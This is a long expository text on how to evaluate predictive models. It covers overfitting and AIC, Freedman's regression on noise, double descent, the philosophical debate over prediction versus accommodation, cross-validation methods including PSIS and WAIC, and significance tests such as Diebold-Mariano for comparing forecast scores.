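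In the example with 20 cases, if the noise variance is known, the expected in-sample total is 27.4 for the model with two coefficients and 23.4 for the model with ten. Adding each model's number of coefficients to its total gives 29.4 and 33.4, which equal the expected totals on new outcomes. The smaller model now has the lower, and therefore better, total.

Akaike's argument assumes a large sample and a model that is at least close to the truth. It also charges for the parameters in the final model, and not for any search that led to them. Another limitation concerns the inputs. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022), in *Cross-validation*, point out that AIC and covariance corrections focus on new outcomes at the old inputs, while users usually care about new inputs as well. (Confusingly, many statisticians call the error at the old inputs "in-sample error", even when the outcomes are new.)

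The difference can be large when a model has many coefficients relative to the number of cases. If the inputs are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero, the expected squared error of least squares at new inputs is σ²(1 + d/(n − d − 1)). With 20 cases and a noise variance of 1, this error is 1.12 for two coefficients, close to the earlier 1.1. For ten coefficients it is 2.11 instead of 1.5, and for eighteen it is 19.

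### Freedman's regression on noise

In 1983 the statistician David Freedman showed how convincing the results of a search through noise can look. He filled a table of 100 rows and 51 columns with random numbers and used the first 50 columns to predict the last. The regression accounted for 50% of the outcome's variance, about what chance would produce with so many predictors. The usual significance test, which allows for the number of predictors, correctly gave a non-significant result (p = 0.53).

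Freedman then kept only the 15 predictors that met a loose significance threshold of 25% and reran the regression, as many analysts do. The new regression accounted for 36% of the variance, and the same test now gave a p-value of 0.0005. Six of the 15 predictors were significant at the 5% level. The test took into account that the regression had 15 predictors, but not that they had been selected from 50.

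On new outcomes at the same inputs, this regression's average squared error would be about 36% higher than that of forecasting the mean every time. The outcomes are unrelated to the predictors, so any variation in the predictions only adds error.

Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2009), in *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox*, warn that the risk of this bias is greatest when there are few data points per variable and little prior knowledge of the system. They examine a method that uses AIC to average over several models instead of relying on a single "best" one.

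The search doesn't have to involve regression. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) recounts a study, described by Leslie Kish in 1959, that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail biting. The researchers found several high correlations, but they had examined so many pairs that some high correlations were likely to appear by chance.

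### Models that fit perfectly and still predict well

Large neural networks seem to contradict this. They can have far more parameters than training cases, fit noisy training data perfectly or nearly so, and still predict new cases well. Statisticians call this benign overfitting, although overfitting as defined earlier is always harmful.

The same behaviour appears in linear regression. Patil and colleagues simulated 100 training cases and fitted models with between 1 and 300 inputs. The true relationship was not linear, so extra inputs helped the model approximate it. As inputs were added, the error on new cases fell at first, then rose steeply as the number of inputs approached 100, where the model had just enough coefficients to fit every training case exactly. Beyond 100 inputs, the error fell again, to its lowest level. This pattern is called double descent.

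The choice of coefficients explains the second fall. With more than 100 inputs, infinitely many coefficient settings fit the training data perfectly. Patil and colleagues used a method that picks the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. With just enough inputs for a perfect fit, only one setting fits perfectly, and it may need huge coefficients that make the predictions swing wildly between the training cases. Adding inputs gives the method more settings to choose from, including some with much smaller coefficients and steadier predictions.

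A model can reproduce all the noise in its training data and still predict well at new inputs. If we replace any forecasting formula's predictions at the 20 training inputs with the outcomes observed there, its in-sample error falls to zero, whether the formula was good or bad. Its predictions at every other input stay the same, so a good formula still predicts well there. The harm is confined to the training inputs, where the expected squared error on new outcomes is 2σ², because both the prediction and the new outcome contain noise. Models that fit perfectly and predict well are less extreme than this example, but the idea is similar. Patil and colleagues note that as the sample grows, such a model's error at new inputs can approach that of the true means, while its error at the old inputs stays at twice the noise variance.

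Efron's formula still holds for a model that fits the data perfectly, giving it n degrees of freedom and an optimism of 2σ². All perfect fits therefore have the same in-sample error of zero and the same correction, so we can't use the in-sample score to tell which of them predict well. In ordinary regressions, a lower in-sample error is at least some evidence of a better model, once we correct for the number of coefficients. The log score doesn't solve the problem, because if the forecast variance is also fitted, it can shrink towards zero, and the in-sample log score then falls without limit.

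Patil and colleagues propose measuring a model's flexibility by the number of coefficients an ordinary least-squares model would need to have the same optimism at new inputs. By this measure, their models become simpler as the number of inputs grows beyond 100, and the best model is fairly simple. This helps to explain double descent, but it does not give modellers a way to avoid new data, because they need an estimate of the prediction error before they can calculate these degrees of freedom. In the classical approach, modellers use degrees of freedom to estimate the prediction error.

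*What is overfitting* (2021) argues that benign overfitting is a puzzle only for those who expect simpler models to predict better. It connects the puzzle to an older dispute in the philosophy of science about whether a theory deserves more credit for predicting new data than for fitting known data.

### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers say that a theory accommodates data if someone designed it to fit them, and predicts data if it fits them without having been designed to. In the nineteenth century, William Whewell argued that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress "the ignorant vulgar" and should not sway scientists. John Maynard Keynes sided with Mill in 1921. He thought that a hypothesis proposed before the data is more credible only because it usually has other support.

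In a thought experiment by Patrick Maher, one person sees the results of 99 coin tosses, which have no visible pattern, then recites them and predicts heads for the next toss. Another person writes down the same list of 100 results before any toss, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Nearly everyone would trust the second person more about the last toss. According to Maher, this is because 99 correct predictions are strong evidence of a reliable method, while reciting known results is no evidence of one.

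Marc Lange changed one detail of the example, making the tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads. The person who has seen the first 99 is then almost as believable as the person who predicted them. This is hard to explain if timing itself matters, but it makes sense if the problem is flexibility. Someone who can recite any sequence has in effect fitted 99 separate numbers, whereas the rule that the tosses alternate leaves almost nothing to fit.

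Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation, or building a theory to fit data already in hand, is a fault only when the method of fitting does not guard against overfitting. In their main example, two scientists have the same data. Penny builds a theory from the first part and accurately predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers from all of it. Penny's success gives her theory no extra support if both arrive at the same theory, or if we can calculate and compare the AIC scores of their two theories. But if we know neither the theories nor how the scientists built them, we should favour Penny's, because a badly overfitted theory would probably have failed on the second part of the data.

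This account also explains cases where accommodation is plainly harmless. In Colin Howson's example, we draw many tickets from an urn of black and white tickets, putting each one back, and conclude that the proportion of black tickets in the urn is close to the proportion we drew. The data support this conclusion well even though we used them to reach it. We have fitted only one number, so by the covariance formula the optimism of the Brier score is at most 0.0005 after 1,000 draws. Hitchcock and Sober give the example of someone who measures a desk at 150 centimetres and concludes that it is between 149 and 151 centimetres wide. A single number fits a single measurement perfectly, but the noise in a tape measure is so small that the optimism hardly matters.

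Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, object that examples like these are about finding a pattern in noisy data, and that the argument does not apply to scientific theories in any strong sense. Hitchcock and Sober think it extends further, because a broad theory such as Ptolemy's astronomy also has parts that its supporters can adjust. The objection matters little for comparing predictive models, because these models are fitted to find patterns in noisy data.

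### When old data are enough

The same equation can deserve different treatment under AIC depending on where it came from. When a cubic curve is fitted to data, AIC penalizes it for its four coefficients. If someone then writes down the fitted curve with its numbers filled in and calls it a new model, it has no adjustable coefficients. The penalty disappears, so the curve beats every simpler model. Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober, who brought Akaike's work to philosophers' attention in 1994, raised this problem themselves. They compared the new model's AIC score to the reading of a kitchen scale after someone has tossed a coin and added 10 kilograms for heads or subtracted 10 for tails. The result is right on average, but anyone who knows the coin landed heads knows this reading is too high.

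Fatollahi and Alishahi think this solution rejects too many scores as unreliable. Suppose a theory had specified the same cubic, including its coefficients, before anyone looked at the data, and that cubic then turned out to be the best-fitting curve. Forster and Sober's argument would seem to make its score unreliable too, although the close fit is excellent evidence for the theory. Fatollahi and Alishahi conclude that the usual trade-off between fit and simplicity is reliable only if there is a reason, independent of the current data, to consider each model.

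The covariance formula supports this distinction. Different noise would have changed the fitted curve but not the theory's curve, so the fitted curve has an optimism of four units of log score and the theory's curve has none. The theory's curve can still score well on a particular sample by luck, but its expected score on that sample is the same as on new data from the same source. Since the two curves are identical, they will predict future data equally well, but we can trust the past score more as a guide when the curve came from the theory.

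A model can therefore be tested on old data if it was fixed in full without reference to those data. Suppose engineers derive a formula for overnight temperatures from physics and measurements in another country. They can test it on forty years of local records, even though all the records are older than the formula. A well-known scientific example is the slow shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for decades when Einstein published general relativity. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, notes that philosophers often count the shift as a prediction of the theory because it seemingly played no part in the theory's construction.

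A model is "fixed in full" only if it was also chosen without using the data. Each of the 32 lists of rain forecasts described earlier was fixed in advance, and none had any optimism on its own. The best of the 32 did, because it was selected using the data. Fatollahi and Alishahi make the same point about considering too many candidate models without a good reason for each.

Existing data can also test a theory if they did not influence it. In an example from John Worrall, physicists use the light and dark bands from one experiment to calculate the wavelength of sodium light. Those bands cannot count as a successful prediction of the wave theory, because the wavelength was chosen to match them. With that wavelength, the theory then predicts the result of a different experiment. This result is a fair test because it had no influence on the theory, whichever experiment took place first.

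In practice, it is much easier to check when data arrived than whether anyone used them. Douglas and Magnus imagine a scientist who secretly collects data, adjusts a theory to fit them, and then publicly "predicts" the same result. Even with honest scientists it can be hard to tell, and historians still disagree about how Einstein used Mercury's orbit. Dellsén points out that old data do have one advantage, because nobody can have faked them to support a theory that was built later to fit them. But a forecaster who wants to show that a model has no optimism can most easily defend a test on outcomes that have not happened yet.

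## How can performance on unseen data be estimated from the data at hand?

A test on future outcomes is hard to dispute, but it can take years. Someone choosing between two models of five-year cancer survival would have to wait five years for the first results. The usual substitute is to set aside part of the existing data, fit the model to the rest, and score its forecasts of the part set aside.

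*A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009) traces the idea of holding out data to Larson's 1931 warning about in-sample scores. According to the survey, the method became so popular because it works with almost any model and any score, while corrections such as AIC suit only particular scores and kinds of model. This holds as long as the held-out cases come from the same source as the others and are independent of them.

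### Hold-out, K-fold and leave-one-out

The simplest method is to split the data once, usually at random. We might fit the model to four fifths of the cases and score it on the held-out fifth. This takes only one fit, but the model is fitted to fewer cases and its score is an average over even fewer. *Optimal Hold-Out Size in Cross-Validation* (2025) describes the trade-off between a larger training set, which gives a better-fitted model, and a smaller test set, which gives a noisier score. Both problems matter with a hundred cases, but neither matters much for a simple model with a hundred thousand.

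K-fold cross-validation uses every case for both fitting and scoring. We divide the data into K parts of equal size, called folds, and fit the model K times, each time leaving out one fold and scoring the forecasts for it. Each case then has one score, from a fit that did not include it, and we average these scores. Leave-one-out is the extreme version, in which each fold is a single case and K equals the number of cases, n.

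People normally go on to use a model fitted to all the data, not one of the K models fitted during cross-validation. Cross-validation therefore scores a procedure for building a model. Every step of that procedure that uses the outcomes, including any search for useful inputs, has to be repeated within each fold. Otherwise, information about the hidden outcomes leaks into the fit.

Fitting to fewer cases makes a model look worse than it will be when fitted to all of them. This bias is easy to calculate for the earlier regression example, with 20 cases and a noise variance of 1. The expected squared error at new inputs was 1 + d/(n − d − 1) for a model with d coefficients, so we only need to replace n with the number of cases in each fit.

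| Method | Number of fits | Cases in each fit | Cases scored | Expected error, 2 coefficients | Expected error, 10 coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One held-out fifth | 1 | 16 | 4 | 1.15 | 3.00 |
| 5-fold | 5 | 16 | 20 | 1.15 | 3.00 |
| 10-fold | 10 | 18 | 20 | 1.13 | 2.43 |
| Leave-one-out | 20 | 19 | 20 | 1.13 | 2.25 |
| Actual model, fitted to all 20 | | 20 | | 1.12 | 2.11 |

The bias is much larger for the model with more coefficients, which can reverse a ranking. If the eight extra inputs do matter, and leaving them out adds 1.2 to the smaller model's noise variance, the actual error is 2.46 for the smaller model and 2.11 for the larger. But five-fold cross-validation gives, on average, 2.54 for the smaller model and 3.00 for the larger, so the worse model appears better. Leave-one-out ranks them correctly, with estimates of 2.48 and 2.25.

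### How many folds?

More folds reduce bias but require fitting the model more times. They may also affect how variable the estimate is, though advice on this conflicts. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical researchers, warns that estimates may become more variable with many folds, because the folds become small and strongly dependent. With leave-one-out, any two training sets are almost identical, so one might expect the errors to rise and fall together.

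O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, call this claim misleading. They divide the variance of the estimate into a part due to which data were collected and a part due to how the data were split. K-fold cross-validation removes most of the second part, because it scores every case exactly once and uses every case in K − 1 fits. Holding out a single fifth of the data means scoring only a fifth of the cases, so the variance is about five times that of K-fold cross-validation if the fitted model hardly changes from one training set to another. Overlapping training sets make the errors correlated, but O'Connell and Speiser prove that in large samples these correlations add up to the same total for every K. Leave-one-out can split the data in only one way, so it has no variance from splitting. It has the lowest variance of any K-fold method under conditions they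 regard as normal.

Their proof assumes that most of the variance comes from the separate effects of individual cases. Some fitting methods are too erratic to meet this assumption. *The Structure of Cross-Validation Error* (2025) notes that for certain algorithms the leave-one-out estimate is identical to the estimate from a single hold-out, so the extra fits add nothing. But for ordinary regressions, the case for using as many folds as the computer can handle is now fairly strong. O'Connell and Speiser also find that, for a fixed number of fits, one run with many folds is usually better than several runs with few.

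The AUC is an exception, because it compares pairs of patients, one with the disease and one without. Ordinary K-fold only compares pairs within the same fold, and leave-one-out has no pairs to compare. O'Connell and Speiser recommend leaving out one pair at a time instead.

Most people use five or ten folds for cross-validation, largely to reduce computation. *Minimax Limits of k-Fold Cross-Validation via Majority* (2026) says that there is still no principled method for choosing the number.

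### Ten tosses, seven heads

A coin lands heads seven times in ten tosses. Model A gives heads a probability of 0.5 on every toss. Model B learns the chance of heads from the data, starting from a uniform prior, which treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After seeing h heads in m tosses, B gives the next toss a probability of heads of

(h + 1) / (m + 2)

Model A's total log score over the ten tosses is 10 ln 2 = 6.93. The chance that fits the data best is 0.7, and with this value B's score would be −7 ln 0.7 − 3 ln 0.3 = 6.11, which is lower, so B looks better in sample.

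For leave-one-out, we hide each toss in turn. When we hide a head, B sees six heads in nine tosses and gives the hidden toss a probability of 7/11. When we hide a tail, B sees seven heads in nine tosses and gives tails a probability of 3/11. The total is

−7 ln(7/11) − 3 ln(3/11) = 7.06

Model A doesn't learn from the data, so its score is still 6.93, and it now leads by a small margin. An eighth head would have put B ahead by 5.96 to 6.93. How large a lead must be before we trust it is a separate problem. After all ten tosses, B gives heads a probability of 2/3, so it will predict future tosses better than A if the true chance of heads is above about 0.585.

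A single held-out set would be even less reliable here, because the winner depends on which tosses are held out. If we hold out two tosses at random, there is a 47% chance that both are heads. B is then fitted to five heads in eight tosses, gives each held-out head a probability of 0.6, and beats A. A wins if at least one of the held-out tosses is a tail.

Leave-one-out can also mislead in a particular sample. Fitted to five heads and five tails, B gives heads a probability of 0.5, the same as A, so the two models would predict future tosses equally well. But hiding a head leaves four heads and five tails, so B gives the hidden head a probability of 5/11. Each hidden tail also gets 5/11, and B's total is 7.88 against A's 6.93. Leave-one-out estimates B's average performance over many samples of nine tosses, and B usually does worse after those than after this unusually balanced sample.

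### Forecasting forwards

Unlike the coin tosses, most economic and weather data have an order that matters. Suppose a price changes each day by an independent random amount with mean 0 and variance 1. The best forecast of tomorrow's price is today's, with an expected squared error of 1. Leave-one-out would hide one day's price and keep the prices from the days before and after. The midpoint of those two prices has an expected squared error of only 0.5, but a forecaster couldn't use it because the later price isn't known yet. A flexible curve through past prices could do very well in such a test and still be badly wrong just beyond the last observation.

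We can estimate performance on unseen data by scoring forecasts in the order they would have been made. We fit the model to the data up to a given day, score its forecast for the next day, add that day to the data, and repeat. In 1984, the statistician Philip Dawid called this approach "prequential", a blend of "predictive" and "sequential". If users need forecasts a week ahead, each forecast should use only data available a week before the outcome.

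For the ten tosses, B's first forecast is 1/2, and each later one depends only on the earlier tosses. Its total log score is ln 1320 = 7.19, whatever the order of the seven heads and three tails. This total equals minus the logarithm of B's marginal likelihood, as Gneiting and Raftery explain. It is higher than the 7.06 from leave-one-out because B's early forecasts were based on very little data.

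Those early forecasts can dominate the result. If we instead estimated the coin's chance of heads by maximum likelihood, the model would give heads a probability of 1 after an opening run of heads, and its score would become infinite at the first tail. Forward tests therefore often start scoring only after a minimum amount of data. Bayesian statisticians call this leave-future-out cross-validation. It can still take a lot of computation, since in principle we have to refit the model for every forecast.

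Gneiting and Raftery suggest a related method for data with no natural order. The model predicts each case from a random selection of the others, and the size of the selection is also random. Like forward scoring, this tests a model on both small and large amounts of data, but the result does not depend on an arbitrary order. The method also works with scores other than the log score, such as the CRPS.

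### New patients and new places

Many data sets contain several observations from the same patient, school or place. The right way to split the data then depends on whether the model will make predictions for patients already in the data or for new ones.

Suppose a study takes four blood pressure readings from each of many patients. In suitable units, the patients' long-run averages have a variance of 4, and each patient's readings vary around their own average with a variance of 1. One model predicts a reading from the average of the same patient's other readings. Another uses only the result of a genetic test that accounts for half of the variance between patients.

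| Model | Expected error, one reading left out | Expected error, whole patient left out |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's other readings | 1.33 | 5 |
| Genetic test | 3 | 3 |

If we leave out one reading at a time, the first model can use the patient's three other readings and scores much better than the genetic test. For a new patient, it has no readings to use and can only predict the average of all patients, so the genetic test scores better. Both columns are correct, but one measures how well the models predict another reading for a patient we already have data on, and the other how well they predict readings for a new patient.

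Leaving out all of a patient's data at once is called leave-one-group-out cross-validation. Folds can also contain several whole groups. *Model validation in machine learning* gives the example of 600 segments of data from a smaller number of participants. Five-fold cross-validation that keeps each participant's segments together estimates how well a model works for new people, whereas leaving out one segment at a time does not, despite using far more folds.

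### Corrections that need only one fit

Leave-one-out can take thousands of fits, so statisticians have looked for ways to get nearly the same answer from a single fit. In least-squares regression, each outcome has some weight in its own prediction, called its leverage. Dividing the outcome's in-sample error by one minus its leverage gives exactly the prediction error it would have if the model were fitted without it.

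Generalized cross-validation simplifies this by using the average leverage, d/n. In the example with 20 cases, dividing the in-sample errors of 0.9 and 0.5 by (1 − d/n)² gives 1.11 for two coefficients and 2.00 for ten, fairly close to the actual errors of 1.12 and 2.11.

AIC also needs only one fit. For the ten tosses, its correction of one unit per parameter turns 6.11 into 7.11, close to the leave-one-out score of 7.06. Stone (1977) explained this kind of agreement in *An Asymptotic Equivalence of Choice of Model by Cross-Validation and Akaike's Criterion*. Leaving out a case moves the best-fitting parameters slightly away from it, so that case scores slightly worse. Stone argued that, for models fitted by maximum likelihood, these small losses add up to about one unit per parameter in a large sample.

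We can check this on the coin. With maximum likelihood, a hidden head gets probability 6/9 and a hidden tail gets 2/9. The leave-one-out total is 7.35, which is 1.24 above the in-sample score. With 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the difference is 1.002.

Stone's result requires that the model can produce the true distribution. Suppose we fit the mean of a normal distribution but wrongly fix its variance at 1 when the true variance is 4. AIC still adds one unit for the one parameter, but the in-sample score is too low by four units on average. Leave-one-out accounts for all four units, at least in large samples, because it measures the loss directly on observations left out of the fit.

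Stone also showed that the two methods keep a single unnecessary parameter about 16% of the time, however much data we have. Adding the parameter improves the in-sample score by half of a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom, and the methods keep it whenever that improvement exceeds the penalty of one unit.

Bayesian models need a different correction because they average over many parameter values instead of choosing the best-fitting one. The widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) takes the total log score of the model fitted to all the data and adds a penalty for each case. The penalty is the variance of that case's log-likelihood over the posterior (the distribution of plausible parameter values given the data). The penalties add up to an effective number of parameters.

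The fitted model B gives heads a probability of 2/3, so its total score on the ten tosses is 6.13. The penalties add 0.91, for a total of 7.05, almost exactly the leave-one-out score. B's single parameter counts as slightly less than one full parameter because the prior partly determines it.

AIC, WAIC and leave-one-out all estimate the expected total log score on new data, which is minus the elpd. According to *Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Bayesian Model Comparison in Large Data* (Magnusson, Andersen and colleagues, 2020), WAIC and leave-one-out agree in the limit of large samples, but leave-one-out is more robust in smaller ones, especially with outliers or weak priors. Leave-one-out also makes clear which prediction task it imitates. A WAIC calculated over single blood pressure readings estimates performance on new readings from the same patients, even if we want to know about new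 patients.

### Reweighting instead of refitting

Most software for Bayesian models represents the posterior by several thousand parameter values drawn at random from it. Producing these draws can take hours, and leave-one-out would repeat this for every case. Importance sampling instead reuses the draws from the full data. To remove a case's influence, it weights each draw by 1/p, where p is the probability of that case's outcome under the draw. Draws that predicted the outcome well count for less, because the outcome helped to make them plausible.

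The estimated leave-one-out probability simplifies to one divided by the average of 1/p. For the coin, each draw is a possible chance of heads. The average of 1/p over B's posterior is exactly 11/7 for a head and 11/3 for a tail, so the probabilities are 7/11 and 3/11, the same as we found by hiding tosses.

With a limited number of draws, the average can be unreliable. If p is tiny for a few draws, those draws get huge weights and dominate the average. This happens when leaving out a case would change the posterior a lot. With nine heads and one tail, the tail is the only evidence that the coin doesn't always land heads, and the weights for leaving it out have infinite variance.

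Pareto-smoothed importance sampling (PSIS) makes the largest weights less erratic. It fits a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard curve for extreme values, to these weights and replaces them with values from the curve. With 4,000 draws, it replaces about 190 weights. The curve has a shape parameter, k, which measures how quickly the chance of even larger weights falls off. In our example, the exact k for a toss that landed tails is 0.25 with seven heads and 0.5 with nine. When k is above 0.7 for a case, the estimate for that case is unreliable, and the usual advice is to refit the model without it.

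Tiruvaskar and Gordon (2026), in *Leave-one-out comparison of ultralight dark matter and environmental models*, followed this advice when they compared four models of the gravitational waves produced by pairs of giant black holes. They had only five data points, one per frequency band, and several models had k above 0.7 for the first point, so they refitted every model five times, leaving out a different point each time. The results hardly changed, which shows that an estimate can be accurate even when a high k indicates that it could be wrong.

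For very large data sets, even reweighting every case can take too long. Magnusson and colleagues first calculate a quick approximation, such as WAIC, for all the cases, and a more accurate score for a small random sample of them. They then use the average difference between the two in the sample to correct the total. The same sample can be used for every model, so the method is well suited to comparisons.

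### When refitting gives the wrong answer

Researchers usually treat refitting the model for every fold as the gold standard. To check whether it deserves this status, Vehtari and Bockting (2026), in *When can we trust Bayesian cross-validation computation?*, tested refitting and several shortcuts on up to 37 combinations of a model and a data set. They ran each method 100 times on each combination, with 4,000 draws. About half of the combinations left out single observations, and the others left out whole groups.

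Refitting alone was not accurate enough to serve as the reference for the tests, so Vehtari and Bockting combined the draws from each refit with the draws from the full-data fit, using a formula that limits the influence of any single draw. For this reference, they also used four times as many draws and averaged 100 runs.

Of the 37 combinations, 24 used a model in its original form and 13 used a modified version. For 18 of the 24, refitting had a typical error of less than one unit of total log score, and for another the error was 1.2 units. For the other five, refitting made the model look worse by 5 to 78 units.

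The largest error, 78 units, came from an outcome far outside the range the model predicted. Such an outcome may have almost no probability under most draws but a high probability under a very few. A sample of 4,000 draws tends to miss those few, so the average probability comes out too low. Using 16,000 draws reduced the error only to 69 units. A second kind of failure occurred with 316 folds, where small errors in the same direction added up to 5 units. A third kind, with errors of about 48 units, occurred when the left-out groups had up to 120 observations each. The model had to predict the characteristics of an unseen group, and hardly any of its predictions fitted so many observations at once.

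PSIS was accurate when k was at most 0.7 for every fold. When many folds were above 0.7, it usually overestimated the model's performance, sometimes by more than 300 units. When refitting fails, it tends to err in the opposite direction, so comparing one model's PSIS score with another's refitting score is risky unless both scores pass their checks.

Leaving out whole groups is particularly difficult for PSIS. Riha, Jedhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation*, explain that a model often has parameters for each patient, such as a personal average. The draws from the full data contain values that already fit the patient's readings. Without those readings, the parameters could be anywhere in the range found among patients, and the draws cover little of that range. It helps to average over all the values a new patient might have before calculating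 the weights. Vehtari and Bockting's 13 modified models did this. Before the change, PSIS had overestimated the performance of those that left out whole groups by 7 to 340 units. Afterwards, its average error was at most 0.38 units for all but one of them.

The averaging has to be accurate, because the usual warnings can't detect a mistake in it. In one test, a common approximation that replaces the range of possible values with a normal curve gave a total that was off by 22 units, even though all the values of k were below 0.7 and every run passed its checks.

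Vehtari and Bockting deliberately chose difficult combinations, so these results don't show how often the methods fail in ordinary use. They recommend starting with PSIS, which takes little computation and is often good enough, and moving to methods that take more only if its checks fail. They put refitting every fold last, together with the method they used as a reference.

Sometimes the better response to inaccurate scores is to change the model. On a data set of cockroach counts, refitting and all the shortcuts gave inaccurate scores for a Poisson model, which requires the variance of a count to equal its mean. For a negative binomial model, which allows the counts to vary more, every method came within about one unit of the reference. Vehtari and Bockting see little reason to calculate a model's score precisely when simpler checks already show that another model fits better.

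## When is a difference in score large enough to trust?

Even an exactly calculated score depends on which outcomes happened to occur. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, list several forecasters' probabilities that the Washington Nationals would win each of the seven games of baseball's 2019 World Series. Over these games, the average Brier score is 0.295 for probabilities taken from betting odds and 0.302 for the forecasting website FiveThirtyEight. An imaginary fan who always favours the Nationals scores 0.274, and a constant 50% forecast does best, with 0.25. But over ten years and 25,165 games, the betting odds beat the constant forecast by about 0.009.

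### The standard error of a paired difference

To judge how much of a gap could be luck, we take the difference between the two models' scores on each case. Suppose there are n independent cases, and the differences have a standard deviation of s. Then

standard error of the average difference = s / √n

standard error of the total difference = s × √n

With many cases, the observed difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is a 95% interval for the expected difference.

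In the ten-toss example, B's log score is 0.24 better than A's on each head and 0.61 worse on each tail. These differences add up to a lead of 0.13 for A. The standard deviation of the differences is 0.409, so the standard error of the total is 1.29. The 95% interval runs from a lead of 2.4 for B to a lead of 2.7 for A, so we can't tell from these tosses which model is better.

Pairing matters most when some cases are much harder than others. Suppose each model's Brier scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, and the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.82 because both do badly on the hard cases. The paired differences then have a standard deviation of 0.15. If we scored the models on separate sets of cases, it would be 0.35, and each model would need 5.6 times as many cases for the same precision.

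When two models are scored on the same cases, the gap between their averages should be judged against the standard error of the paired difference, not by whether the models' separate error bars overlap. With 1,764 cases and a gap of 0.01, that standard error is 0.0036, so the gap is 2.8 standard errors. The separate 95% bars still overlap heavily, because each extends 0.012 in both directions.

The formula assumes independent cases. If a test set has four readings from each patient, we can average the differences within each patient first and use the number of patients as n.

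### How many cases are enough?

Suppose the true gap between two models' expected Brier scores is 0.01, and the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.15. That standard deviation would arise if the forecasts differed by 0.15 on events that are about as likely as not. The 95% margin equals the gap when

n = (1.96 × 0.15 / 0.01)² ≈ 860

With 860 cases, the interval excludes zero only about half the time, because the observed gap is equally likely to fall above or below the true one. To have an 80% chance of excluding zero (80% power), we replace 1.96 with 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80, which raises the number of cases needed to about 1,760.

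| True gap in Brier score | Cases for a margin equal to the gap | Cases for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 220 | 440 |
| 0.01 | 860 | 1,760 |
| 0.005 | 3,460 | 7,060 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many cases. Before a test, the standard deviation has to be estimated from a pilot sample or from similar models.

Tests with too few cases also overstate the gaps they detect. With 860 cases, an observed gap is significant only if it is at least as large as the true gap, so significant results overstate the true gap by about 40% on average.

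### The Diebold–Mariano test

Forecasts of successive days or months are often not independent. Suppose two weather models each forecast a week ahead, every day. If a storm turns unexpectedly on Thursday, it can spoil all the forecasts already issued for the following days, so the model whose forecasts are further off will score worse several days in a row.

The economists Diebold and Mariano published a test in 1995 that allows for this. It divides the average difference by a standard error that includes the correlation between nearby differences. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026), which compares machine learning with older methods for predicting Canadian unemployment and inflation, gives the usual formula for forecasts h steps ahead:

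DM = d̄ / √((γ₀ + 2γ₁ + … + 2γₕ₋₁) / n)

Here d̄ is the average difference, γ₀ is the variance of the differences, and γₖ is the covariance between differences k steps apart. The sum stops at h − 1 because the errors of ideal forecasts h steps ahead are unrelated when they are h or more steps apart, as *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains. In a large sample, values of DM beyond ±1.96 are significant at the 5% level.

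The allowance can be large. If the correlation between differences is 6/7 for adjacent days and falls in equal steps to zero for days a week apart, the sum is seven times γ₀. In that case, 860 daily forecasts contain about as much information as 123 independent ones.

The covariances are hard to estimate from short series, so economists usually multiply DM by a correction published by Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold in 1997:

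√((n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n) / n)

For forecasts twelve steps ahead, the correction shrinks the statistic by 38% with 30 cases but only 6% with 204. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026), a study of inflation forecasts, applies it even with 204 to 208 observations.

In small samples the estimated variance can even be negative, which leaves no standard error to divide by. If the score differences for forecasts two steps ahead alternate between +1 and −1, γ₀ is 1 and γ₁ is close to −1, so the sum γ₀ + 2γ₁ is about −1. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, found that negative estimates are frequent at sample sizes economists use. One remedy is an estimator that gives less weight to covariances at longer lags, which guarantees a positive result.

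A more serious problem arises when one model leads for years and then the other does. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (Coroneo and Iacone, 2024) shows that the test becomes less able to detect a better model as this persistence grows. Beyond a certain point, the test has no power and wrongly reports differences between equally good models. Plotting the score differences over time before relying on the test can reveal this persistence.

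### When one model contains the other

Two models are nested if the smaller one is the larger one with some coefficients fixed at zero. If those coefficients really are zero, the two models' predictions converge as the data used for fitting grow, and the numerator and denominator of the DM ratio both shrink towards zero. The ratio then may not follow a normal distribution, so ±1.96 may be the wrong cut-off.

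With limited data there is another difficulty, because noise in the unnecessary coefficients makes the larger model predict worse. Let e be the smaller model's error on a case, and let δ be its prediction minus the larger model's. The larger model's error is e + δ, and its square is

(e + δ)² = e² + 2eδ + δ²

If the extra inputs are useless, e is close to pure noise and the middle term averages about zero, so the larger model's squared error is higher by δ² on average. The Clark-West test subtracts δ² from that error before comparing the two models, so useless inputs give an average difference of about zero.

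The Clark–West test checks whether the extra inputs carry any information, not which fitted model predicts better. In the earlier regression example with 20 cases, if leaving out the eight extra inputs adds 0.5 to the noise variance, the expected squared error is 1.68 for the smaller model and 2.11 for the larger. With enough test cases, the test would still favour the larger model.

Forecasters usually want to know which fitted model does better, and Giacomini and White's 2006 test is better suited to that question. Choe and Ramdas explain that it requires each model to be fitted to a window of limited length, such as the latest ten years. The noise in the coefficients then never disappears, and it counts against the larger model. Forecasters can also use the test to check whether one model does better in conditions they can recognise in advance, such as recessions.

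Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, offer a method for when we don't know whether two models are equivalent. They add a small random disturbance to both the numerator and denominator of the DM ratio, which keeps the denominator away from zero.

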